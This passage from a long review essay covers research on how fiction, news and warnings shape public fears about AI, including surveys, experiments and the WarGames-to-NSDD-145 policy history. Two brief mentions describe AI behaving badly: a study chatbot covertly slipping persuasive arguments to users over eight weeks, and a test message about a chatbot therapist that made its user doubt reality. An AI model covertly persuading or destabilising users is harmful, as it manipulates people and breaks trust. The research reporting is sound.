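| Make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Let people live forever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Provide smarter weapons (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make people more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
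| Let computers become more powerful than people (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |

Only the hopes for ease and immortality drew more excitement than concern. More people were worried than excited by the other two hopes, a perfect friend and a stronger army. The fear of uprising came third, behind fears of being replaced or left alone. The survey described uprising as computers becoming more powerful than people, which could happen without rebellion or killing, so it did not measure how many people feared extinction. Cave and colleagues also admit that they blurred two of the fears by mentioning relationships in the sentence on obsolescence, which they had meant to be about work.

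The table offers little support for the idea that people fear what they have heard about in stories, since the best-known fears were not consistently the most worrying. Only 20 per cent had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, but this tied for the most worrying idea. Becoming more machine than human was the least familiar idea and still worried 38 per cent. Evidently a one-sentence description can alarm people who have no film in mind. However, respondents may have forgotten where they met an idea, and comparing eight ideas is a weak test of what influences any one person.

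People also rarely mentioned fiction when describing AI in their own words. Only 14 of the 622 people who gave a description did so. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title nearly repeats the question, and two named *The Terminator*. By comparison, a quarter of the 622 mentioned robots and about 8 per cent expressed anxiety, sometimes in a single word such as "creepy".

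### Exposure to films and news

Measuring the effect of AI films requires a comparison group of people who have seen none, and there are few such people. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of people had seen none of the listed AI films, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. The paper's own survey covered 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, and 40 per cent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows. Slightly more had learned from social media and television reports, and only 13 per cent from using a product that contained AI.

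Kelley and colleagues also asked people what feelings the words "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. About 23 per cent gave a worried answer. The share was 33 per cent in Canada and 30 per cent in the United States, but 9 per cent in India. Hollywood films alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap, because Indian audiences can watch them too. Part of the gap may come from the survey itself, since online panels in India favour city dwellers and people there may give pollsters more agreeable answers. The researchers classed mentions of Skynet or the Terminator as "futuristic" rather than "worrying", which was sensible because people can name a film without being afraid of it.

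Before ChatGPT, positive coverage of AI in the *New York Times* generally exceeded negative coverage, though worries about losing control had grown in the later years, according to a study of three decades of articles by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, summarised in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). A 2024 study by Pablo Sanguinetti and Bella Palomo compared newspaper headlines from before and after ChatGPT's release using an "AI anxiety index", which measures how far a headline presents AI as an independent and mysterious force. After the release, the amount of coverage increased and headlines scored higher on the index. In the technology magazine *WIRED*, positive and negative language both became stronger over time, according to research cited in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe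 and colleagues, 2025).

These studies measure tone and broad themes. They do not show how often a typical reader comes across the word "extinction" or a reference to Skynet, and a simple count of such mentions would be hard to interpret. For example, the Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll describes the risk of AI escaping control as "once the stuff of science fiction". A count would record this as a reference to fiction, although the phrase implies that the danger is now real. The older findings do weaken one common story about the public's fears, because the *New York Times* was giving its readers a fairly hopeful picture of AI for most of the period in which people were watching *The Terminator* and its sequels.

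### Viewers who like technology

Several studies have compared how much science fiction people watch with what they think of new technology. Most found that frequent viewers are more enthusiastic. Paul Brewer and colleagues reported in 2022 that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI, and other researchers have found the same for gene editing and space probes. Karim Nader and colleagues, also in 2022, linked people's views of AI to the entertainment they watched. There are exceptions, including a 2018 study in which science-fiction viewers had more reservations about robotics.

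A February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults measured support for uploading a human mind to a computer and for making other planets habitable, neither of which is yet possible. Participants rated how often they watched science fiction from 0 to 3 and their support for each technology from 0 to 4. Each step up the viewing scale was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for making other planets habitable. The most frequent viewers were therefore almost a point more favourable to mind uploading than people who hardly watched. Following science and technology news had a stronger association, at about 0.4 points per step for both technologies.

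The researchers controlled for age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion, total viewing time and how closely people followed science news. Many of the stories these viewers knew were dark, such as one in the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man keeps uploaded minds as slaves. The researchers suggest that even a menacing story can make a technology vivid and exciting, which would explain the result. But people who already like bold technology may choose to watch science fiction, and the researchers could not distinguish between these two explanations using the survey.

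A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose 200 people often watch films about AI and 200 rarely do. Of the frequent viewers 120 are afraid of AI, or 60 per cent, compared with 80 of the others, or 40 per cent. At least three different histories could produce these numbers:

1. The films frightened people. Without them only 80 of the frequent viewers would have been afraid, so the films account for the other 40.
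2. Fear came first. There were 200 frightened people, of whom 120 sought out films on the subject, and 200 calm people, of whom only 80 did.
3. The films had no effect and neither did the fear. People who follow technology closely tend both to watch such films and to be afraid, as in the table below.

| | Often watch | Rarely watch |
|---|---|---|
| Follow technology closely | 150 people, 105 afraid (70%) | 50 people, 35 afraid (70%) |
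| Do not follow it | 50 people, 15 afraid (30%) | 150 people, 45 afraid (30%) |
| Everyone | 200 people, 120 afraid (60%) | 200 people, 80 afraid (40%) |

Within each of the first two rows, viewers and non-viewers are equally afraid. The difference in the bottom row appears only because most of the frequent viewers follow technology. If following technology made people calmer, the same arithmetic would make science fiction appear to reassure them. A researcher who asked about interest in technology could detect the third history by comparing people within a row, as the 2024 survey did with science news. But researchers cannot control for a factor the survey didn't measure, and they cannot use controls to tell whether the films or the fear came first.

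In 2023 YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. Using the tools may have alarmed people, worried people may have wanted to see the tools for themselves, or people who read a lot about AI may have been more likely both to use the tools and to worry.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers could also understate the influence of films. People learn the plot of *The Terminator* from jokes and headlines without seeing it, so films might have influenced both groups even if a survey found no difference between them.

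### How people use the films

Interviews can show how people use stories they know. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) draws on interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The students imagined a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately said what they expected to happen.

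Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction unprompted. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of them had raised the subject themselves. One student, asked to imagine a terrible future, answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

Hardly anyone mentioned fiction in "Scary Robots", but that British survey asked people to explain what AI is, while the Hungarian interviewers asked for a dystopia. Films are an obvious source for a dystopia but not much help in explaining AI. The two results are therefore compatible, and the high figure from Budapest is not the share of people whose opinions come from films.

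Vicsek and Pinter found that the students distinguished between the futures they could imagine and the ones they expected. Most thought the films exaggerated a real problem, and many thought anything like them was 100 or 200 years away. Two considered science fiction highly realistic, while six considered it completely unrealistic. The students could talk at length about machine dictatorships but had less to say about good futures, which consisted mostly of better healthcare and robots that did the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and blame the shortage of hopeful stories. That is plausible, though a happy society may also be harder to describe than a war, whatever people have watched.

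If the students are typical, films shape how people picture AI more than what they expect from it. Sixty students from one city cannot establish this, and people do not always know what has shaped their expectations. The later group, many of whom had used ChatGPT, relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs. A few students had come to think better of AI because they found the films so negative. Vicsek and Pinter see a danger in that reaction, since people may dismiss a real problem because it sounds like a film plot.

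## Experiments on stories and warnings

Experiments can show whether films and warnings cause fear, which the surveys could not, because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Researchers have tested the label "killer robots", scenes from dystopian films, a whole film about a robot, and news about extinction. A few minutes of reading can make people more worried about an AI catastrophe, at least immediately afterwards. The evidence that films about hostile machines do the same is much weaker.

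### The label "killer robots"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty against weapons that choose their targets without a person's approval. Its critics have accused it of using science fiction to scare the public. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this in 2013 and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines make targeting decisions. Half read about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots" or "killer robots". Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40 per cent of the whole sample strongly, and the wording made almost no difference. A majority also supported the idea of a campaign for a ban, under either name. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

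With 500 people in each group, chance can easily produce a difference of up to six percentage points, so Carpenter could have missed a small effect. Two opposite effects could also have cancelled each other out. A reader of the blog suggested that the label might make people think of *The Terminator* and take the subject less seriously, and Carpenter replied that she had considered both possibilities. Her result is still good evidence against the large effect that critics had alleged.

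In 2018 Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a more elaborate experiment, which they summarised in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half answered before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that they had films in mind, and half answered afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the words "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the keenest fans were more strongly opposed if asked about films first.

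Young and Carpenter could randomise the reminder but not how many films people had seen, so the greater opposition among fans may have other causes. The extra effect of the reminder on fans is experimental evidence, but it comes from a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will often find one that seems to react. A list of titles is also a very weak treatment. Most of the sample presumably knew of *The Terminator* already, so the experiment measured the effect of briefly thinking about such films, which may be much smaller than the effect of growing up with them.

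In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave a nationally representative sample a text that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Some people also saw a picture of a virtual assistant, a personal robot or a menacing AI from a film. The progress text led to more support for AI than the Pandora's box text. The pictures did not change opinion by themselves, but the effect of the text depended partly on which picture came with it.

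Arguments seem to matter more than labels. In Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), another researcher replied to Carpenter that public support for the weapons rises when people read that they are necessary. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the common complaint that journalists mislead the public by describing AI as if it were a person. They edited published articles into two versions, one stating that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other stating that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Each of 718 Americans read one version, about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. On 12 of the 13 measures, the results favoured the view that the wording made no meaningful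 difference. Such language may still be inaccurate, and Hou and colleagues point out that years of it could have an effect that one sitting does not.

### How to read a treatment effect

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments, with 973 people in all, on whether dystopian fiction affects political attitudes. Participants read passages from *The Hunger Games*, in which a teenage girl defies a cruel government, and watched almost 18 minutes of scenes from the films. A control group answered the same questions without reading or watching anything. Everyone used a slider, from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable"), to judge five ways of acting against an unjust government. The table combines the three experiments and covers 550 people. Jones and Paris calculated the differences before rounding.

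| Action | Control group, average | *Hunger Games* group, average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 | −1 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 | +6 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 | +5 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 | +7 |

The row on violent protest shows how to read such a result:

1. Chance decided who got *The Hunger Games*, so the two groups should have had much the same views beforehand.
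2. Afterwards one group averaged 27 and the other 21. The difference of 6 points is the estimated treatment effect.
3. Two random groups always differ a little by luck. Jones and Paris estimate the typical size of such an error at about 2 points. Researchers usually allow for twice that in either direction, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points. That range does not include zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation.
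4. The 6 points are a distance on the slider, not a number of people. Everybody may have moved by 6 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 60.

Reports can easily make this effect sound larger than it is. 27 is almost 30 per cent more than 21, so a newspaper could truthfully report that the films increased acceptance of violent protest by almost 30 per cent. But the average viewer still thought violent protest was mostly unjustified. In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe similar results as increases in "percentage points", which a reader could mistake for the share of people who had changed their minds.

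The researchers also checked other explanations. In an experiment with 408 students, one group watched fights and car crashes from the *Fast and Furious* films and did not become significantly more accepting of political violence, so violent scenes alone do not explain the result. Few participants could have been answering to please the researchers, because only two of the 973 guessed the hypothesis.

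Jones and Paris also argue that fiction can be more powerful than news, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their 2016 experiment, students who read and watched news about violent protests in Thailand averaged 23 on violent protest, compared with 30 for the *Hunger Games* group. But students who saw nothing averaged 25, and the gap between 25 and 30 is small enough to be due to chance. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and make it easier for a result to count as significant.

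These experiments show that fiction can change a judgement about real politics, at least for a few minutes, though they were not about AI. A story about rebels made rebellion seem more acceptable, but Jones and Paris found no evidence that their stories reduced trust in politicians or people's belief that they could influence politics. If fiction about AI works the same way, it may affect which responses people think are justified, such as destroying a machine or disobeying the company that owns it, more than how likely they think a disaster is.

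### A whole film about a friendly robot

Most experiments use short extracts, but Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two complete films and questioned them again about two weeks later. In *Robot & Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012) is about a man who says he has invented a time machine, and it does not involve robots.

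Students who saw the film *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of what a care robot was, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not clearly more willing to use such a robot. Their average willingness was only 0.16 points higher, and the sample was so small that the true effect could be anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

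Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the film increased acceptance of robots indirectly. It gave students a clearer idea of the robot, those with a clearer idea tended to feel that robots fitted their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. The film caused the first step, because students were randomly assigned to watch it. The other two steps are only correlations, which an existing liking for robots may explain. Appel and colleagues also suggest that understanding a robot better may put some people off, which would explain why the film had so little overall effect. This fits the interviews in Budapest, where films gave students vivid pictures of AI but did not necessarily determine what they expected.

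The effect of a gentle comedy about a helpful robot is weak evidence of how *The Terminator* affects people. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about dangerous human arrogance might have the opposite effect. They also cite research by David Rapp and colleagues, who found that people use information from a story to answer questions about the real world, but do so less when the story has a fantastical setting. Viewers may therefore discount a killer robot from the future more than they would discount a corrupt mayor in a realistic drama.

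### Testing the distraction claim

According to the distraction claim, talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for sex and political ideology. The experiments took place in February, May and June 2024. Half of the participants in the May experiment were British, and all other participants across the three experiments were American.

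Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, all five were about catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content, not style. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be.

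If warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than others do. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A dash marks a measure that Hoes and Gilardi do not report for that experiment.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
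| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would be serious (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, as intended. Most of the other changes were the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. The exception was the drop of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would be less serious. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and applied a stricter standard of significance, because three or four of 69 nonexistent effects would be expected to look real by chance. By that standard, the drop in May narrowly missed significance, and the increases of 0.12 and 0.36 fell well short. The larger experiment in June did not find the drop again.

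People in all the groups thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They thought the two would be about equally serious. The question allowed people to give both a high score, even though one of them could be the end of humanity.

That feature of the ratings also limits what the experiments can show about distraction. Someone can give ten out of ten to extinction, deepfakes and job losses all at once, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Philip Ball and the entertainment unions were mainly worried about this kind of competition when they complained in September 2026. A week of headlines about extinction could push a story about deepfakes out of the news even if readers stayed just as worried about deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that readers aren't distracted, but they did not test newsrooms or governments.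 In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the paper's title, saying that talk about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

### Before and after a warning

Other researchers have asked people for their views before and after giving them a warning. This is cheaper than a randomised experiment, but the results are harder to interpret because answers can change for reasons other than the warning. For example, people may guess what the researcher hopes to find, or think harder the second time.

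*AI x risk in the news* reports tests of several media items about extinction. People's typical concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale after they saw an item from *The Economist*. The analysis suggests that trusted sources may be more persuasive, which is plausible, but the items presumably also differed in their arguments. An earlier study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, covered Americans and Dutch people. A commenter on *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* warned against generalising from people who sign up to Prolific, 74 per cent of whom had preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump.

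In the study of human-like language, Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and serious harms from AI. After reading it, these people had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The result was about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had changed their views than if it had not. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but the questions on that subject were different before and after reading, which may explain some of the change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to extinction.

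The most detailed study of this kind is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience also asked questions. In the main survey question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded.

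The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, because people had to choose between seven broad bands and the middle answer moved from the band of 40 to 60 per cent into the next one up. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| Had heard or read of the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
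|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew little about the subject changed their answers the most, perhaps because they were hearing the argument for the first time. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less worried and the rest didn't change their answers, but two people are too few to show much about experts.

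The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument on the average rise from the effect of spending an hour in a room with its author and then answering the same questions again. The audience was also not typical. Its median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Of the 129 people who answered before the talk, 40 are missing from the second survey, and those who left early may have been less impressed. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits, but they didn't survey people again a week later to see whether the change had lasted.

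### Concern without action

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of the 18 messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

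This method gives a clear ranking because people cannot call everything compelling, but it only compares the messages with one another. All six themes might persuade many people or hardly anyone, and the test had no comparison group that saw no message. Trippenbach and colleagues also did not observe anyone signing or writing anything.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme would have been average. Another writer might have produced better messages about extinction. Several members of the team believe the risk of extinction is real and work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI risk, so they had no obvious motive to make those messages fail.

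Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of extinction raise concern without reducing concern about present harms, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that such warnings are the least likely to mobilise people. These findings can both be true. In an invented example, a woman rates her worry about extinction at 4 out of 10 and her worry about her job at 8. After she reads a warning, her worry about extinction rises to 6 and her worry about her job stays at 8. If asked which message would make her write to her senator, she still chooses the one about jobs, and would do so until her worry about extinction passed 8.

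Even people who are very worried may not act, because they also need to believe that something they do could help. Trippenbach and colleagues found this problem with their most successful theme, the threat to jobs. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. This advice is sensible, since someone who thinks a disaster is certain has little reason to sign a petition against it. The research behind it included 8,255 Americans, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

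Trippenbach and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The message test did not check any of this, but a later study, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is relevant to the last point. It introduced a system that helps people write a short story about how an event would affect their own lives. In one experiment, some of the 1,007 participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, some of the 894 participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups read a story by an expert or used the system to write about something unrelated.

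Writing a personal story made both dangers feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). An effect of that size would move a typical person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 14 places higher. But making a danger feel personal did not reliably change what people wanted the government to do about it. The effect on support for policy was 0.54 standard deviations for protecting satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the writers on science funding with people who had written about something unrelated, the difference in support could have been due to chance. Part of the gap between the two topics may come from the questions, because the researchers used a more sensitive set for satellites.

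Neither experiment was about AI risk, so it is hard to say which of their subjects extinction would resemble. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that satellite security is less divisive than science funding. They also found larger effects among people who knew less about the subject, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard. This suggests that persuasion may get harder as AI becomes more familiar and more partisan.

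A message's average effect may also be a poor guide for a campaign. A message that bores nine people and persuades the tenth to become a full-time activist would do badly in a test like that of Trippenbach and colleagues, but it might be very useful for starting a movement. Their own experience is an example, since they say in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved all of them to act. They conclude that people in the AI safety community are unusual.

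### Longer exposure and other audiences

Survey experiments can exaggerate what happens in ordinary life, because participants are paid to read a text and answer questions while it is fresh in their minds. Hou and colleagues even excluded people who failed a reading test. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. In a conventional survey experiment with 1,406 people, one open conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income moved opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale. In a separate field experiment, a chatbot slipped in arguments while people used it for other things over eight weeks, and the effect was only a tenth as large. Hidden arguments may be weaker than open ones, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason for caution in applying results from a ten-minute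 survey to months of real life.

Experiments can also understate the influence of stories, for the same reason surveys can. Almost everyone in a control group already knows the plots, so researchers can measure only the effect of one more reminder. The two errors are in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger for films about AI.

Only Appel and colleagues used a complete film. Among researchers who studied stories or warnings about AI, they are also the only ones to report answers from weeks later. Jones and Paris came close to the experience of watching a film, but not one about AI. Researchers could fill much of this gap quite cheaply by inviting several thousand people to watch one of three films at home: one about a hostile AI, one about a friendly AI and one without AI. A month later, in a survey that did not mention the films, they could ask about extinction, present harms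 and policy, and include a real petition to see who signs.

They would also need to do this in more countries. The experiments on AI described here were done almost entirely in the United States, with some participants from Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. In the 2019 survey of eight countries, Indians gave worried answers about AI much less often than Americans did. A warning might have more effect on people hearing it for the first time, as it did at Harvard, or less effect on people who associate AI mainly with better jobs and medical care.

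## Traces of fiction in policy

People who think stories influence governments usually tell an anecdote about one powerful viewer. Four questions help in judging such an anecdote:

1. Did the person who made the decision know the story beforehand?
2. Did the government then do something about the danger in the story?
3. Did the people involved credit the story, and did they do so at the time or years later?
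4. Would they have acted the same way without it?

Whether a story influenced political leaders depends on whether they would have acted anyway. This is the hardest thing to find out, because nobody can observe what a president would have done without seeing a particular film. Historians look instead for other causes and for earlier steps towards the same policy. A story may also change only the timing. If a mayor watches a film about a flood and orders a barrier that engineers have already designed, the film may have saved the town a year of waiting, but it didn't produce the design.

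### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a computer at NORAD, the military command that watches for missile attacks on North America. He thinks he has found a game, and the computer nearly starts a nuclear war. Lawrence Lasker, who co-wrote *WarGames*, knew Ronald and Nancy Reagan from his parents' dinner parties. He arranged for them to see the film, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*.

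Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983. The following Wednesday he met cabinet members, military advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Soviet Union. In *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how Reagan put down his index cards, recounted the plot while some legislators suppressed smiles, and asked General John Vessey, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, the first presidential directive on computer security. Kaplan (2016) bases the account on interviews and documents from the Reagan Library, so it doesn't depend on one person's memory.

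Nobody disputes that Reagan saw the film. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was in the room and recalls that Nancy Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking whether it could really happen. The president's doctor, referring to the scene in which the hero works a payphone with the ring from a drinks can, said that it could and that he had done it himself.

The directive created a steering group and the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, and it put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting computer systems. The committee issued its own governing procedures, so MEL Magazine is wrong to report that it never formed. Congress later took back much of the authority that Reagan had given the NSA.

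It is less clear that Reagan's officials needed the film. The United States already had a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and in the summer of 1983 a member of the National Security Council's staff brought together a small group to rewrite it. A CIA memo of 7 September, filed with an early NSA draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), dates the group's first meeting to 29 August. Neither the memo nor the draft mentions *WarGames*. The memo expresses concern that the draft covers computers as well as telecommunications, which "significantly changes the scope" of the policy, and calls the NSA's proposed role controversial.

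These dates fit both explanations. The group met less than three months after Reagan's question and added the subject he had asked about. But the NSA had its own reasons to propose the addition, which stood to give it a great deal of power. The technology had also changed. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the signed directive, justifies treating telecommunications and information systems together on the ground that the distinctions between them "have begun to disappear". A later draft told agencies to continue the work they had begun under the 1977 directive, so the White House evidently saw the new policy as partly a continuation of the old one. In the summer of Reagan's question, the FBI also tracked down a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had got into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and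 a New York cancer hospital. Officials would have heard about them without the film, though newspapers kept comparing them with the boy in it.

Kaplan writes that for the people who drafted NSDD-145, the president's question was "already very old". *WarGames* had brought him a warning that the engineer Willis Ware first gave in a 1967 paper, sixteen years earlier. Ware wrote that anybody with the right skills could roam through a network once they had entered one part of it. He later advised the film's writers, who doubted that a military computer would be reachable by telephone. He told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends.

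Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, concludes that a Hollywood film raised the issue more effectively than years of advice. He is probably right that the film did more to get Reagan's attention. But Vessey could answer within a week only because he passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA and already knew the answer. A film about a danger that no official recognised would have prompted only a polite reply.

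Bankston also gives the film some credit for the first federal laws against hacking. In New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), he reports that lawmakers watched clips of it at their hearings. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony by Congress's auditors, found the directive in line with the main recommendations of a House subcommittee. Because Congress had been watching the film too, this agreement between Congress and the White House is not good evidence that officials were reaching the same conclusion without it.

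On this evidence, the 1977 policy would probably have been revised even without the film. The film seems to have made the revision more urgent and may have helped get computers included.

The most frightening character in *WarGames* is a computer that cannot tell a game from a war, but the directive addressed hackers rather than computers that make decisions. David Scott Lewis, a hacker on whom the writers partly modelled their hero, told MEL Magazine that both superpowers afterwards took weapons offline and put more people in control of them, though he cites no document for this. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, had told the writers before they finished the script that he liked their message about keeping humans in the loop, so at least one senior officer already held that view.

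### Other stories about Reagan

Bankston ranks *WarGames* as the second most important case, after the Strategic Defense Initiative, the plan for space weapons that would shoot down Soviet missiles. A council organised by the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle sent Reagan reports on the subject, and according to Bankston, Reagan took language from them for the March 1983 speech that announced the plan. If so, two science fiction writers influenced policy, but by lobbying, as the physicist Edward Teller also did. Reagan had been troubled since a 1979 visit to NORAD by the lack of any defence against missiles. Others trace the plan to a death ray in a film Reagan made in 1940, or to the glass domes that protect Martian cities in novels he read as a boy, but these theories rest only on resemblance.

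Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He says the president watched films for entertainment and had formed his opinions long before. As a loyal former aide, Weinberg has a reason to say so, but he concedes that *WarGames* stayed on Reagan's mind. Reagan's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. In October 1983 he recorded that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed", but the entry doesn't show that the film changed his policy.

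The scholar David Kirby uses the term "WarGames effect" for scientists who advise film-makers in order to win support for a cause. His examples include the advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects from space heading for Earth, who wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking the danger seriously. Kirby says public hearings followed. But some officials must have started taking the danger seriously before the films came out, because astronomers had watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994.

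### Campaigners who avoided the Terminator

The political scientist Ian Reynolds (2023) writes that science fiction has directly influenced politics in some cases, including its use by groups that want to ban killer robots. Charli Carpenter interviewed many of these campaigners and attended the first United Nations meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014. Her account in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) suggests that science fiction films hindered the campaigners more than they helped.

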